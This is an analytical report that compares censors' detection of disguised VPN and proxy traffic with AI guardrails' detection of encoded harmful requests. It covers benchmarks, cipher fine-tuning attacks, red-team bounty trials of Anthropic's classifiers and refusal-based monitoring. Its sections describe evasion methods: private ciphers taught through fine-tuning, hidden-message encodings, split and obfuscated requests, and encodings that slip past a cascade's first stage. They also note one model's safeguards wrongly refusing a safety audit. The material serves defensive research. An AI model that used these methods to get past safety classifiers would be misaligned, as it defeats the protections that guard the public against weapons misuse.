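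Wails and colleagues wait until a server has received enough connections, then check what share of them the detector flagged. If the share is above the midpoint between f and t, they classify the server as a proxy. To keep the probability of error for each server below α, the number of connections m must be at least

m = ln(4/α²) / (t − f)²

To keep the probability of misjudging a server to one in a million, their neural network needed 32 connections to that server. A much weaker detector, which caught 25% of proxy connections and wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary ones, would need 530. Even a poor detector can therefore judge a server reliably if the server receives enough connections.

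The test data included about 411,000 servers. When the researchers judged each server by a single connection, they wrongly flagged more than 1,000. After at most 38 connections per server, the method produced no false positives and still found all 15 of the researchers' own proxy servers. This was a small sample of proxies, all at fixed addresses. The method cannot judge servers with little traffic, and it is poorly suited to Snowflake, where volunteers' proxies come and go.

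The formula also assumes that errors on different connections to a server are independent. But a legitimate server whose traffic always looks unusual will appear more suspicious with every connection. The delay detector had a similar problem with email, which made up less than 1% of the traffic at Merit but caused about a third of the false flags. Xue and colleagues estimate that exempting email would cut the false positive rate from 1% to between 0.6% and 0.7%.

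An AI developer could combine evidence from all of an account's requests. This would help against someone who sends encoded requests for weeks, but do little against someone who needs only one answer or keeps opening new accounts.

The next table applies the precision formula to the results of the live-network studies, using the same two illustrative base rates as before.

| Detector and target | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 is forbidden | Correct flags if 1 in 20 is forbidden |
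|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, obfs4 | 98% | 3% | 3% | 63% |
| Neural network, obfs4 | Nearly 100% | 0.29% | 26% | 95% |
| Filter and probes, ordinary OpenVPN | 86% | At most 0.0039% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Inner handshakes, Trojan (a TLS-based proxy) | 74% | 0.054% | 58% | 99% |
| Inner handshakes, obfs4 | 44% | 0.61% | 7% | 79% |
| Delay, various proxies | About 20% | 1% | 2% | 51% |

The studies used different traffic and different rules for which connections to count, so the table is a poor guide to which detector is best. For obfs4, the inner-handshake tests needed a separate version that accounted for its padding, and the 0.61% applies only to traffic in unrecognised protocols. Combining several connections to each server would improve most of these figures.

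### Russia's blocking in 2026

Russia has recently blocked large parts of the networks that host VPN servers, which suggests it accepts much more collateral damage than China did with its 2021 rules. Since November 2019, Russian law has required every telecom operator to install filtering equipment. According to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), the equipment lets the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter traffic and block services at its own discretion.

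On 4 August 2026, users across Russia reported that their VPNs had stopped working. Radio Svoboda's *Роскомнадзор затруднил работу популярных VPN-сервисов*, citing Telegram news channels, reports that the regulator Roskomnadzor had restricted addresses belonging to more than 20 popular hosting companies. Mikhail Klimarev, director of the Internet Protection Society, said the regulator had worked with Russian technology companies to identify dozens of networks that circumvention services used, then limited access to them. TechRadar's *'The largest in history:' Russia blocks over 20 popular VPNs* reports that the blocking affected more than 20 VPN services and covered entire address ranges. Some users had regained access by the next day, but it is unclear whether the VPN companies had moved their servers or the regulator had eased the restrictions.

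Blocking increased again after the parliamentary elections in September. Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) relays reports from ten VPN services that faced tighter restrictions within a week. One had to replace eight servers in five days. Two others said Roskomnadzor had blocked the addresses of all their servers. Alexey Kozlyuk, who chairs the VPN Guild, an industry group, said the August campaign was gradually intensifying and that some services had noticed no increase.

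These accounts come from VPN companies, their users and activists. They are good evidence that many services failed at about the same time, but unlike the Beijing measurements, they were not controlled. They do not give a detection rate or false positive rate, establish how the regulator found each server, or measure the damage to legitimate services. Companies that host VPN servers usually host ordinary websites and business systems too, so blocking whole address ranges almost certainly disrupted some of these, but the number is unknown.

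Meduza reports that Russia's budget for the next three years includes nearly 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering, a record. The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026) reports, based on a government programme document seen by Forbes, that Roskomnadzor spent 2.27 billion rubles on filtering with machine learning. These sums indicate how important filtering is to the government, but not how well it works.

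In October, Kommersant's *Власти собирались выявлять VPN-сервисы с помощью ИИ* (2026) quoted a source as saying that the Ministry of Digital Development had proposed a target of blocking VPNs with 95% effectiveness using AI. Neural networks would have analysed the characteristics of 70% of blocked circumvention services, according to Govorit Moskva's *«Ъ»: в Минцифры предлагали добиться 95-процентной эффективности блокировки VPN*, a summary of the same report. The ministry said the current draft of its national AI plan contains no such information. Russia already uses algorithms to analyse traffic, but these do not count as AI. Amir (2026), in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs*, reports that the machine-learning filter has separate funding, so it may go ahead without the target.

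Russia's 95% effectiveness target has no accompanying limit on false positives, so meeting it would not show that the blocking was accurate. "Effectiveness" could mean the share of VPN services that stop working or the share of VPN connections that the filter catches. Suppose the filter catches 95% of VPN connections, and 1 connection in 20 uses a VPN. With a false positive rate of 1%, 83% of the blocked connections would be VPN connections, compared with only 33% at a rate of 10%. An agency that only has to meet a target for blocked VPNs has little reason to prefer the more accurate filter. Industry experts quoted in TechRadar's *Russia's next tool to fight VPNs appears to be AI* warned that legitimate traffic could be caught as well.

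### What a censor gains by accepting more damage

When a censor blocks a whole address range, it blocks every VPN server and every legitimate server in it. Both t and f are 1, and the formula becomes

precision = b

If 1 server in 20 in the range belongs to a VPN, 95% of the blocked servers are legitimate. But the censor only needs to know roughly where the proxies are, and no longer has to recognise any disguise. The block stops both perfect and crude imitations of ordinary web traffic, as well as protocols that nobody has seen before.

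The VPN company can still move to new addresses, as the one that replaced eight servers did. The censor then has to find them, and may have to block ranges with fewer VPN servers and more legitimate ones. If it starts with the ranges where VPNs are most common, each further block will tend to cut off more legitimate servers for each VPN server it stops.

Most of the direct harm falls on the people who own and use the blocked services, and the censor may suffer little. Heavy blocking can also increase demand for circumvention. Meduza says demand for VPNs in Russia surged as the authorities blocked popular social media and messaging apps. Higher demand raises the base rate of circumvention traffic, so a larger share of the censor's flags will be correct, but the censor also has many more connections to stop.

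A guardrail that refused every request it could not read would make a similar trade. Its precision would equal the share of unreadable requests that are harmful, which is probably very low. An AI company that refused customers too often would also lose them to competitors, and published refusal rates for deployed guardrails are well below 1%. The company could reduce the damage by applying the rule only to accounts that had already triggered other alarms, but then a new user's first request would get through.

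## Benchmark tests of guardrails on unfamiliar encodings

Most developers want a guardrail that can distinguish harmful encoded requests from harmless ones, rather than one that refuses everything it can't read. How well a guardrail does this depends on how familiar the encoding is. An encoding is known if the guardrail has a decoder for it or was trained on examples of it. A new variant works on the same principle as a known encoding, such as a familiar cipher with a different key. A new family works on a principle that no known encoding uses. Most published tests use known encodings, some use new variants, and very few use new families.

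### Decoders for known encodings

Removing *Reflex-Guard*'s decoder in effect turned a known encoding into a new one. The detection rate fell from 100% to 7%. The average harm score fell from 0.63 to 0.09, well below the 0.25 at which the guardrail blocks a request, so very little of what the classifier had learned from plain text carried over to the encoded text.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) decodes requests disguised by a standard text encoding, a simple letter cipher or translation into a less common language, then passes them to Llama Guard, an open guardrail model from Meta. Llama Guard alone blocked 2.6% of harmful requests in the text encoding, 4.8% in the cipher and 32.7% in translation. DecipherGuard blocked 98.7%, 84.9% and 76.3%, respectively.

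Part of that gain came from extra training. The developers also trained Llama Guard on ten types of attack, including the three disguises, and this version blocked 92.3% of all attacks without any decoder. To reach that total, it must have blocked at least 74% of the disguised requests, even if it blocked every attack of the other seven types. But the extra training used only attacks, all labelled unsafe, so the guardrail may have learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

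The guardrail's published false positive rate of 1.12% was measured on 2,000 harmless requests in plain English, so it doesn't show how often the guardrail flags harmless text in one of the three disguises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the guardrail's performance on disguises it has not seen is also unknown. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 8% of the guardrail's flags would be correct at the published rate, and the false positive rate might be higher for disguised text.

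### Harmless requests in code

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Each model received the requests in plain text and again in a superficial character substitution that all four could read. The researchers measured the models' own refusals, not the verdicts of a separate guardrail, but a guardrail could make the same mistakes.

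| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

A test that used only harmful requests would rate all four models as safe against this encoding, with Llama slightly ahead. To find out whether a model is responding to harm or to appearance, the researchers calculated

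harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

The gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 82 percentage points in plain text to zero under one character substitution, while Qwen kept a gap of 61 points. Under a second substitution, Qwen refused 86% of harmful requests and only 9% of harmless ones, so even a small model can sometimes judge encoded text by its content. Mistral could not read the second substitution at all and refused every request.

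The wording around the encoded text also mattered. These tests usually put the text in a template that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it. When the researchers put plain text in the same template, they found that two of the four models were reacting more to the announcement than to the encoded characters, with the template causing most of the loss in the harm gap.

The researchers also checked eleven papers on disguised attacks and two benchmarks of mistaken refusals, and none had measured refusals of harmless encoded requests. The studies of live network traffic, by contrast, compared disguised connections with millions of ordinary ones, some of which looked random.

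### Using the answering model as the decoder

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tried a more general method than a fixed decoder, using the model that would answer the request:

1. The model transcribes any text it finds in an image.
2. It restates the request in plain words, without answering it.
3. A separate guard judges the restatement.
4. In a stricter version, the guard also judges the text as it stood before the restatement.

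In principle, this works for any encoding the model can read. The researchers tested it on eleven encodings, five in text and six in images, with five guards and two answering models.

Four of the guards read only text. They blocked none of the harmful requests sent as images, but blocked between 67% and 90% of them when given transcriptions. A separate experiment measured the effect of transcription alone on harmful and harmless image requests.

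| Guard | Increase in harmful requests blocked | Increase in harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 points | 9 points |
| ThinkGuard | 69 points | 26 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 points | 70 points |
| WildGuard | 84 points | 69 points |
| GuardReasoner-VL (already reads images) | 17 points | 28 points |

Adding a decoder improved Llama Guard 3 and ThinkGuard by almost the same amount, but mistaken blocking rose about three times as much for ThinkGuard. WildGuard improved by 14 points more than Llama Guard 3, but its mistaken blocking rose nearly eight times as much. A decoder gives a guard more text to check, and a guard that blocks too much plain text will also block too much decoded text. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, so mistaken blocking would probably rise less on ordinary traffic.

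Restating a request can also remove evidence that it is harmful. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests written as program code, but only 21% after the model turned them into prose. This drop prompted the stricter version.

Most studies report how often each disguise succeeds on average. Someone who can retry needs only one disguise to work, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues also calculated

combined success = (1/n) Σ max(s₁, s₂, … s₁₁)

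where n is the number of harmful requests, and each s is 1 if that disguise got the request answered and 0 if it did not. With the best guard and no decoder, the average disguise worked on 17% of requests, but at least one of the eleven worked on 66%. If the disguises had succeeded independently of one another, the combined figure would have been about 87%, so to some extent they worked on the same requests.

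A user needs only one disguise that gets past the guardrail, whereas a disguise in the 2013 Skype tests had to pass every check. The user's advantage is smaller if the provider notices the failed attempts.

The stricter version lowered combined success to 43% with the best guard, but the system then refused 83% of the harmless benchmark requests, compared with 26% for the answering model alone. Pairing the method with a different kind of defence lowered combined success to 30%, with harmless refusals at 84%. None of the 30 configurations in the main experiment kept both combined success at or below 40% and harmless refusals below 70%.

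All eleven disguises came from published research or from the researchers themselves, so the results are mostly evidence about known encodings. The researchers added four of the disguises six weeks after fixing the decoding instructions. Against those four, the decoder still made a significant difference in eight of ten pairings of guard and model, which is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on preparing for each disguise.

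### Ciphers that customers teach to a model

Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A customer can misuse this service by teaching the model a private cipher and then training it to answer harmful requests written in that cipher. The training data then contains only harmless text and text that filters cannot read.

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark to test defences against such attacks. They fine-tuned separate copies of an open 70-billion-parameter model on seven ciphers, and other copies for ordinary purposes such as answering questions about proteins. Five of the ciphers replace letters with other symbols, so the text is obviously encoded. The other two hide the message inside innocuous-looking English.

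They compared three monitors: an unmodified outside model that read the conversation, the fine-tuned model itself, and a probe trained on activations from several fine-tuned copies at once. The fine-tuned model can read the cipher but may have learned from the customer's data to give wrong verdicts. The probe's training covered four of the seven ciphers.

| Cipher | Familiarity to the probe | Outside model | Fine-tuned model | Activation probe |
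|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three substitution ciphers | Known | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 100% |
| Hidden message | Known | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Substitution cipher | New variant | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Hidden message | New variant | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Substitution cipher | "New family" | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

On average, the probe caught just over 99% of harmful encoded requests, while a standard moderation filter caught almost none.

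The "new family" cipher is closer to a new variant, because it is a simple substitution like three of the four ciphers in the probe's training data. This makes the probe's result on it less impressive. The results for hidden messages are better evidence for the probe. The outside model caught every request that looked encoded but missed about a fifth of the requests in one hidden-message cipher and more than half in the other.

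The benchmark also has no harmless requests in cipher, and the researchers did not define legitimate use of a cipher-trained model. A monitor that flagged every encoded request would therefore get a perfect score on this part of the test. The researchers instructed the outside model and the fine-tuned model to reject encrypted messages. The probe had no such instruction, but the encoded examples in its training data were all harmful. When the researchers trained it only on plain text, it did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding a single cipher family to the training data improved it sharply. They conclude that the probe learned a general representation of harm, but it may have learned, at least in part, to detect encoded text from the model's internal activations.

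The probe's false positive rates therefore apply to plain text. The paper plots them and calls them "low to moderate". The probe was right at least 99.6% of the time on the ordinary fine-tuned copies, but that figure combines harmful and harmless requests, so it does not give the false positive rate separately.

Youstra and colleagues dropped two stronger ciphers because the model could not produce harmful answers in them even after fine-tuning. This is reasonable for measuring present risk, but it leaves the hardest encodings untested. They also did not try attacks designed to defeat the probe, or encodings that a user explains in an ordinary conversation. A probe might do worse on encodings explained this way, because the model would have had far less practice with them.

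### Auditing a model before release

A provider can also inspect the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. It could read the training data, write code, and question both the original and fine-tuned models. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

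The auditor's method for ciphers resembles active probing. In one audit, it learned a substitution cipher from three training examples and sent a harmful question in that cipher to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model could not interpret the question, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, which the auditor decoded. Nobody had trained the auditor on that cipher, but it had examples supplied by the attacker, which a guardrail may lack.

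The researchers tested the auditor on eight kinds of attack, two of them using ciphers, and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. With every tool available, it caught the attack in 90 of 160 audits of harmful jobs (56.2%) and raised a false alarm in one of 100 audits of harmless ones (1%). With no false alarms allowed, it caught only 10 of the 160, so the 56.2% figure depends heavily on a single audit. Combining ten audits into one verdict was steadier, and with only two of the tools it caught 49.4% and raised no false alarms.

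Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified, since ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, mistakenly made it refuse to work with openly ciphered text, even for a safety audit.

### First contact with a new family

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, came closer to testing a new family. Their guardrail is an activation probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. They looked for a layer of the model where a sentence and its translation produce similar activations, and measured this with

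U = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

A high U means that the layer represents a sentence's meaning more than its language. Across 53 natural languages, U peaked in the model's middle layers. Across 20 ciphers it stayed much lower, so the model did not represent a ciphered sentence as having nearly the same meaning as the original.

The classifier's accuracy followed the same pattern, at 86% for natural languages and 73% for ciphers. It had trained on half of the 73 languages and ciphers, and it averaged 82% on the rest. That average includes both natural languages and ciphers, and some of the ciphers may closely resemble ones in the training data. Several of the benchmarks also contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On two collections of toxic and non-toxic text, accuracy was between 75%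 and 77%.

For the new family, Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on plain English alone, then gave it requests rewritten as pieces of program code. Its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. After fewer than five examples of each format, its accuracy was close to 100%, while the ordinary guard models improved slowly. The second result probably overstates the classifier's ability, because the harmful requests were instructions and the harmless ones came from a collection of online comments. The classifier may have learned to tell those two kinds of writing apart rather than harmful requests from harmless ones.

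Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer could close a gap like this very quickly after obtaining a few examples.

### Stronger guards and unfamiliar languages

More capable guards might close the gap without any special preparation. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), the nearest large test, examined 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. The researchers translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, so any consistent change in a guard's verdicts came from the language. They subtracted the changes that also appeared when they altered only the spacing.

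Small guards were the most likely to miss attacks. The detection rate of one with 9 billion parameters fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their detection rates, but some blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 percentage points. Guards built to check agents were the least stable, and one changed 12% of its verdicts when requests were in Swahili. The effects were also very uneven. Translating a single instruction into Turkish raised the share of the agent's actions that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

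The most capable guards, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed no significant change in errors in any language the researchers tested them on. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers deleted the request. Its verdicts were based on the agent's actions and the data the agent had read, so their stability is not evidence that it handles unfamiliar text well.

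Natural languages also differ from novel encodings because models learn from large amounts of German text and at least some Amharic, while no training data exists for a cipher that a user has just invented. In addition, this study translated the legitimate user's request, not the attack. The results show that size helps a guard stay consistent when part of its input is unfamiliar, but they don't show whether a stronger guard can detect harm inside a cipher.

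### How well models work in ciphered text

Small models often can't use an encoding. The four models that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested could not read two of seven encodings at all, including one of the most widely known. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on a substitution cipher and gave them science questions in it. An 8-billion-parameter model reasoned poorly in the cipher, but the gap between performance on plain and ciphered text shrank as models grew, so larger models are more useful to someone using an encoding.

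Reading a cipher without help is harder. *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 ciphered text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish, French and Polish, along with examples and word meanings, and asked it to identify the language, work out the cipher, recover the original and translate it into English. For every language except Polish, the model consistently guessed that the original was English. Its recovered text was close to random, scoring below 5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the correct text. Models newer than GPT-5.1, which dates from 2025, may do better.

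The paper attributes any success the model had at translating to learning the ciphered text as if it were a new language. A model can therefore make some use of an encoding it cannot break if the user supplies enough vocabulary and examples. A decode-then-judge guardrail, which asks the model to recover the original text, could then fail even though the model can work with the encoded message.

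## Red-team trials and production figures for deployed guardrails

Benchmarks test encodings chosen in advance. In a red-team trial, a participant can keep changing a failed encoding until something works, which is closer to what a determined user would do. Anthropic has published figures from several such trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

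### The first version

The January 2025 version had separate classifiers for the request and the answer. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards for most questions in a subject. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need detailed answers to many questions to build a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong.

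Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points a good answer should contain. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody found a method that answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report that appeared to succeed had exploited a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

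The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests to be practical for everyday use. The developers therefore trained improved classifiers on a smaller model and tested them with automated attacks. The guarded model refused more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. These increases were measured for the second system, so we can't use them to estimate the extra refusals and computation from running the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

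### Checking the answer against the request

Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier because obfuscated answers had got past a classifier that was given only the answer. Their existing input classifier also worked well when given the request and the answer together, so they did not need a new training method. It was larger than the old output classifier, so the new design needed about 50% more computation.

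An exchange classifier may still be too weak to follow an encoding that the user explains in the request. In the first trial of this design, the classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and it guarded the much more capable Claude Opus 4.

### Screening cheaply before checking carefully

To reduce the cost, the developers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checked every exchange, and a larger one checked only those that the first had flagged, about 10% of traffic. If the first classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of traffic goes to the second, then

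average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost. The second classifier accounted for the other 23% while handling a tenth of the traffic, so running it on everything would have cost about 2.3 times as much as the whole cascade.

The production system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

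final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reach the second stage and the system refuses about 50. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since a flag at that point only leads to a closer check.

A probe that scores every token could stop a harmless answer because of one misleading word. The developers therefore trained it on the average of the last 16 raw scores:

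average score at token t = (z₍t₎ + z₍t−1₎ + … + z₍t−15₎) / 16

They also focused training on the parts of an exchange where the probe was most confident of harm, because many harmful answers begin with a harmless introduction that a simpler method would have taught the probe to treat as suspicious.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier. The two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. This difference may help with novel encodings, since an encoding that confuses a classifier reading the text will not necessarily confuse a probe reading the model's activations. However, the red-teamers were not adapting their attacks to the probe, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier did.

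Any cascade is vulnerable at its first stage, because an encoded exchange missed there never reaches the second stage, however capable that stage is. The developers set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection, but that gives no assurance that it would flag an encoding unlike those in the collection. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar system at OpenAI, where a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology before a more computationally intensive one examines it. An encoding that hid the topic could defeat that system at the first step.

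### Results of the four trials

Participants tried to get each design to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computation (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
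|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the methods that defeated the older design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method got all eight answers against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. No bounty participant found such a method for the cascade or the production system.

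The production system refused 0.05% of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a December 2025 trial. The paper's comparison with the 0.38% reported a year earlier overstates the benefit of the new design, because Anthropic's own later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the exchange classifier. The production system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the cascade's computation.

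### What a rate per query can show

The trials received different amounts of effort, so comparing total vulnerabilities would be misleading. Dividing by the number of queries is a reasonable correction, but the counts are very small. Suppose two designs are equally robust and vulnerabilities turn up at random among the queries. If participants found n vulnerabilities in total, and the newer design received a share s of the queries, the chance that k or fewer of them were in the newer design is

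P = Σ C(n, i) · sⁱ · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in its comparison with the older design, and 2 of the 15 vulnerabilities. A split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 25% of the time. For the production system and the cascade, the figure is about 51%, so these trials provide almost no evidence that the production system is the more robust of the two. The evidence is better when the three newer designs are combined. They had 8 of the 21 vulnerabilities despite receiving 59% of the queries, which would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time.

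Queries are also not independent attempts, because a participant learns from each refusal and one success may depend on thousands of earlier failures. A participant who used a program to send many small variations would lower the success rate per query even if the guardrail were no stronger. In the production trial, participants sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, so many of them were probably working quickly or using automation.

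The rules and the guarded model also changed between trials, and the net effect of these changes is unknown. For the cascade and the production system, participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, which may have encouraged them to send more and so lowered the rate. They also received sample questions with marking schemes, which made their job easier. The developers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for methods that answered only a few questions. The guarded model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first trial, then Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

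A low average rate over all queries is a poor guide to what someone can do with a universal jailbreak, which keeps working on most questions until the developer fixes the guardrail. The effort needed to find the first one is more informative, and it depends on who is looking. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, although the bounty trial alone would have suggested that none existed.

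The trials test novel encodings in the sense that participants were free to invent them. But the results combine every kind of attack, so they do not give a detection rate for encodings that were new to the guardrail. They also do not cover someone who needs only one or two answers, because a method that answered five of the eight questions would not count as high-risk.

### How much ability an encoding costs

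An encoding that gets past the guardrail may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when they asked the questions normally. Under two attacks that broke up the request and obfuscated the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%.

Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options. The share of the model's ability above guessing that survives an attack is

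(score under attack − 25) / (74.2 − 25)

The first attack left about 15% of that ability and the second about 49%. Such losses matter a great deal for a task with many steps. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row, and each was as likely to be right as an answer on the test, the chance of getting all ten would be about 5% at the normal score and 0.08% at the score under the second attack. This is only an illustration, since a user can repeat questions and errors on related steps are probably not independent.

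People may not notice that a model's answer is wrong, especially if they lack the expertise to check it. This provides some protection even when a guardrail fails to detect an encoding.

The developers warn against relying on that protection. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that people can probably find other attacks that preserve more of the model's ability. Both measurements also come from a 2025 model. In the fine-tuning experiments by Youstra and colleagues, larger models lost less ability when they worked in a cipher, so an encoding that made Opus 4 nearly useless might degrade a stronger model's answers much less.

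### Guardrails on the models of 2026

Anthropic's guardrails now also cover cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests can look very alike. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement from June, says that the company had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That looks much worse than 0.05%, but a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange has an independent probability r of being flagged, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

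1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

for sessions of n exchanges. With r at 0.05%, this gives 1% for 20 exchanges and 4.9% for 100. Longer sessions could explain part of the difference, and the wider range of subjects and the conservative tuning probably explain much of the rest.

Fable 5 also passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing them. A legitimate user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so the developer can flag more requests. This might also help against encodings, because a weaker model is less likely to be able to work in an unfamiliar one. It would help less if the weaker model could read the encoding but its own guardrail could not.

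Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a similar compromise. Because the model was better at cyberattacks, the company kept a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. The company reported that these classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but triggered more readily than Claude Opus 5's. It also said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence than the earlier trial results because it depends on how hard people have looked for one.

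Some of the legitimate users most likely to trigger false alarms can now avoid the strictest guardrails. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for verification to use Mythos. If many security researchers move to Mythos, Fable's guardrail will receive fewer of the legitimate requests that most resemble attacks, so a larger share of its flags should be correct. Censors rarely have such an easy way to separate proxy users from people whose unusual traffic is legitimate, although they can license some VPNs.

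These measures were not enough for the models that followed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on what safeguards its developers use and how they test them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says this delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

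The decision to hold back releases is a reason for caution about the 2025 results. A classifier can perform well in a trial and still fall short a year later, because each answer that gets through from a more capable model can do more harm. The more capable model may also follow more complicated encodings than the classifier can.

### What an account's history reveals

A person searching for a working encoding usually fails many times first, and each refusal is recorded. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the bounty programme for ordinary work. That cut-off is a hundred times the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

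The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find. At the trial's average pace, the person who found it would have sent about 3,400 queries and received at least 170 refusals, whereas an ordinary account would receive fewer than two refusals over the same number of queries. A developer watching for repeated refusals would have had a good chance of noticing this person well before the attack succeeded.

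These figures come from people who had permission to attack the system and no reason to hide. Attackers without permission could spread their attempts over many accounts or practise on an open model first. A chemist might also be refused far more often than most users, since mistaken refusals tend to cluster around particular kinds of work. An account's history is useful for deciding whom to examine more closely, but a high refusal rate does not establish bad intent.

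A censor and a model developer can both combine evidence over time, but the developer has the full text of each request and answer. A developer that keeps this text can later run a better classifier over it and find encoded requests it missed. A censor that stores encrypted traffic can reanalyse packet sizes and timings, but generally cannot read the contents.

Customers may not want the developer to keep a record of their requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The monitoring can still stop a request when it arrives, but if the developer keeps none of the text, it cannot search past requests for an encoding it learns to recognise later.

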